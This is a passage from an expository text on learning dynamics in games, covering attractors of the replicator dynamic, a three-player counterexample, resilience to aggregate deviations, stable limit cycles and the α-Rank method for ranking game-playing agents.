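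Abbadi and colleagues extend the analysis to the whole follow-the-regularized-leader family and to any number of players. They prove that no player can gain by changing strategy in a way that moves play from a pure profile in a stable set to one outside it. The proof supposes that some player could gain this way. It starts the other players with accumulated payoffs that favor their current strategies so strongly that they barely change for a long time. During that time, the strategy that leads out of the set keeps earning the player more than the current one. The player eventually switches to it and play leaves the set, which contradicts the set's stability.

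Being closed under better responses is therefore necessary, and for product sets it is also sufficient. If no better response leaves a product set, not even through a tie, its content is attracting under every rule in the family. Ritzberger and Weibull had already shown this for the replicator dynamic.

Therefore, if a game has no ties and is weakly acyclic under better responses, the attractors of the replicator dynamic are exactly the pure equilibria. As we saw earlier, most random games with many players, few strategies and at least one pure equilibrium are of this kind. But an attractor only has to attract play from nearby, so this result does not guarantee that learners reach an equilibrium from every starting point.

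For sets that are not products, closedness is not enough. In a counterexample by Abbadi and colleagues, Player 1 chooses Front or Back, Player 2 chooses Left or Right, and Player 3 chooses Top or Bottom. While Player 3 plays Top, the other two play a form of Matching Pennies, with 1 for the winner and 0 for the loser. Player 1 wins at (Front, Left) and (Back, Right). While Player 3 plays Bottom, they have these preferences:

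- Player 1 gains 2 from Front against Left and 1 from Back against Right.
- Player 2 gains from Right whatever Player 1 does: 2 against Front and 1 against Back.

Player 3 gets 1 from Top if Player 1 plays Back, 10 from Bottom if the others play Front and Left, and 0 otherwise. The only sink contains all eight profiles except (Back, Left, Bottom), which no better response leads to.

Suppose Player 3 plays Top and each of the others mixes equally between their two strategies. This point is in the sink's content because the excluded profile, (Back, Left, Bottom), has probability zero. Player 3's expected payoff is 1/2 from Top and 10/4 = 2.5 from Bottom, so Player 3 begins to shift to Bottom. The other two stay near their equal mixture, so about a quarter of the probability that moves to Bottom goes to the excluded profile. Play therefore leaves the content under every rule in the family.

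To rule out such escapes, Abbadi and colleagues propose a condition that they call resilience to aggregate deviations. For every profile s in the set and every profile t outside it, the players' gains from switching alone to their parts in t must add up to at most zero:

Σᵢ [uᵢ(tᵢ, s₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(s)] ≤ 0.

If no better response leaves the set, even through a tie, this condition guarantees that the content is attracting under the replicator dynamic. If the inequality is always strict, the guarantee extends to a wider class of penalties. The six-profile sinks in Shapley's and Jordan's games satisfy the condition, but the inequality is not always strict.

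The counterexample fails this test at (Front, Left, Top). If each player switched alone to their strategy in (Back, Left, Bottom), Player 1 would lose 1, Player 2 would keep the same strategy, and Player 3 would gain 10, for a total of 9. If we reduce Player 3's prize from 10 to 1, no arrow changes direction, but the total falls to zero. The total is also at most zero at the other six profiles in the sink, so the sink's content is now an attractor. The same better-response graph can therefore have a stable or an unstable sink, depending on the size of one payoff.

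Resilience is sufficient but not necessary for a set's content to be attracting. Abbadi and colleagues give an example of a product set that no better response leaves, so its content is attracting. At one of its profiles, one player would lose 3 and the other would gain 5 if each switched alone towards the same outside profile. The total is 2, so the set is not resilient.

### Cycles that always attract

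In *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games*, Biggar and Papadimitriou prove that if a sink is a simple cycle, its content is an attractor of the replicator dynamic, regardless of the number of players or the size of the payoffs. If the cycle has four profiles, the attractor also includes the interior of the two-by-two subgame that the cycle surrounds.

This theorem covers cases that the pseudoconvexity test misses. Suppose Column gets 2 instead of 1 for each win in Shapley's game. At (Scissors, Paper), the gains from switching to rock now add up to −1 + 2 = 1, so the sink is no longer pseudoconvex. But it is still a cycle with only one arrow out of each profile, so its content is still an attractor.

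Learners can also follow a cycle that is not a sink. Biggar and Papadimitriou use a matrix to describe how one lap of such a cycle changes the players' accumulated payoffs. Roughly, the cycle is stable if the matrix has a single largest eigenvalue, this eigenvalue is greater than 1, and the payoffs in its eigenvector make the players follow the cycle in the right order. In the version of fictitious play calculated above, the eigenvalue is θ⁶, or about 270, and each lap is longer than the previous one by this factor.

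The same test works for fictitious play and the replicator dynamic, since a cycle is stable under one exactly when it is stable under the other. The test is fast for a given cycle, but nobody knows whether there is a fast way to find a stable cycle or decide whether a game has one.

### Ranking game-playing agents

*α-Rank*, published by Shayegan Omidshafiei and colleagues in 2019, applies similar ideas to evaluating artificial agents that play games. A list of who beats whom may not produce a ranking, because agents can beat each other in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. The method treats each agent as a strategy in a larger game and studies a Markov chain on the pure profiles.

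In this chain, each player position has a population that normally uses a single strategy. Occasionally a mutant with another strategy appears, and it either takes over its population or dies out. Mutations are so rare that only one population changes at a time, so each move is a switch by a single player, as in the better-response graph. The chain is a noisy version of that graph because switches to worse strategies are also possible, though less likely. The agents' ranking comes from the chain's stationary distribution.

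One example is the Battle of the Sexes, in which two people want to go out together but disagree about where. The populations spend half their time at each of the two outcomes where the players meet and almost none at the other two. As in Young's model, the long-run shares do not depend on where play starts.

### The same preferences with different payoffs

The directions of the players' preferences determine which pure profiles an attractor must contain. They determine the whole attractor if the sink is a product set or a simple cycle. For other sinks, whether the content is stable can depend on the sizes of the gains, as it did on the size of Player 3's prize.

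Whether learners ever reach an attractor can also depend on the payoffs. In the 3×3 game used to compare best and better responses, the upper-left block works like Matching Pennies, and Column gets x by playing R against either of Row's strategies in that block. For any x between 0 and 3, the pure equilibrium (B, R) is the only better-response sink and therefore the only attractor.

Suppose that learners start inside the block, with small probabilities on B and R. Under the replicator dynamic, they circle the block's mixed equilibrium, and Column's average payoff on each lap is 1.5. The logarithm of R's probability therefore changes at an average rate of about x − 1.5. If x = 1, R and B both die out, so the players can circle in the block forever. If x = 2, R's probability grows and play leaves the block. The better-response graph and the attractor are the same in both games.

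The block with x = 1 is not attracting, even though play from many nearby points stays there. Near (T, L), Column may be far more likely to play R than C. Although C grows faster, R can become common first and lead play to (B, R). A prediction based only on attractors omits the many starting points from which play stays in the block. The best-response sink describes them better in this game because it includes the four-profile cycle.

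Abbadi and colleagues show a similar effect in four games that share one better-response graph and differ in a single payoff. In all four, the only attractor is the entire space of mixed profiles, so neither the graph nor the attractor distinguishes them. Yet the replicator paths converge to different parts of the boundary and become more complicated from one game to the next.
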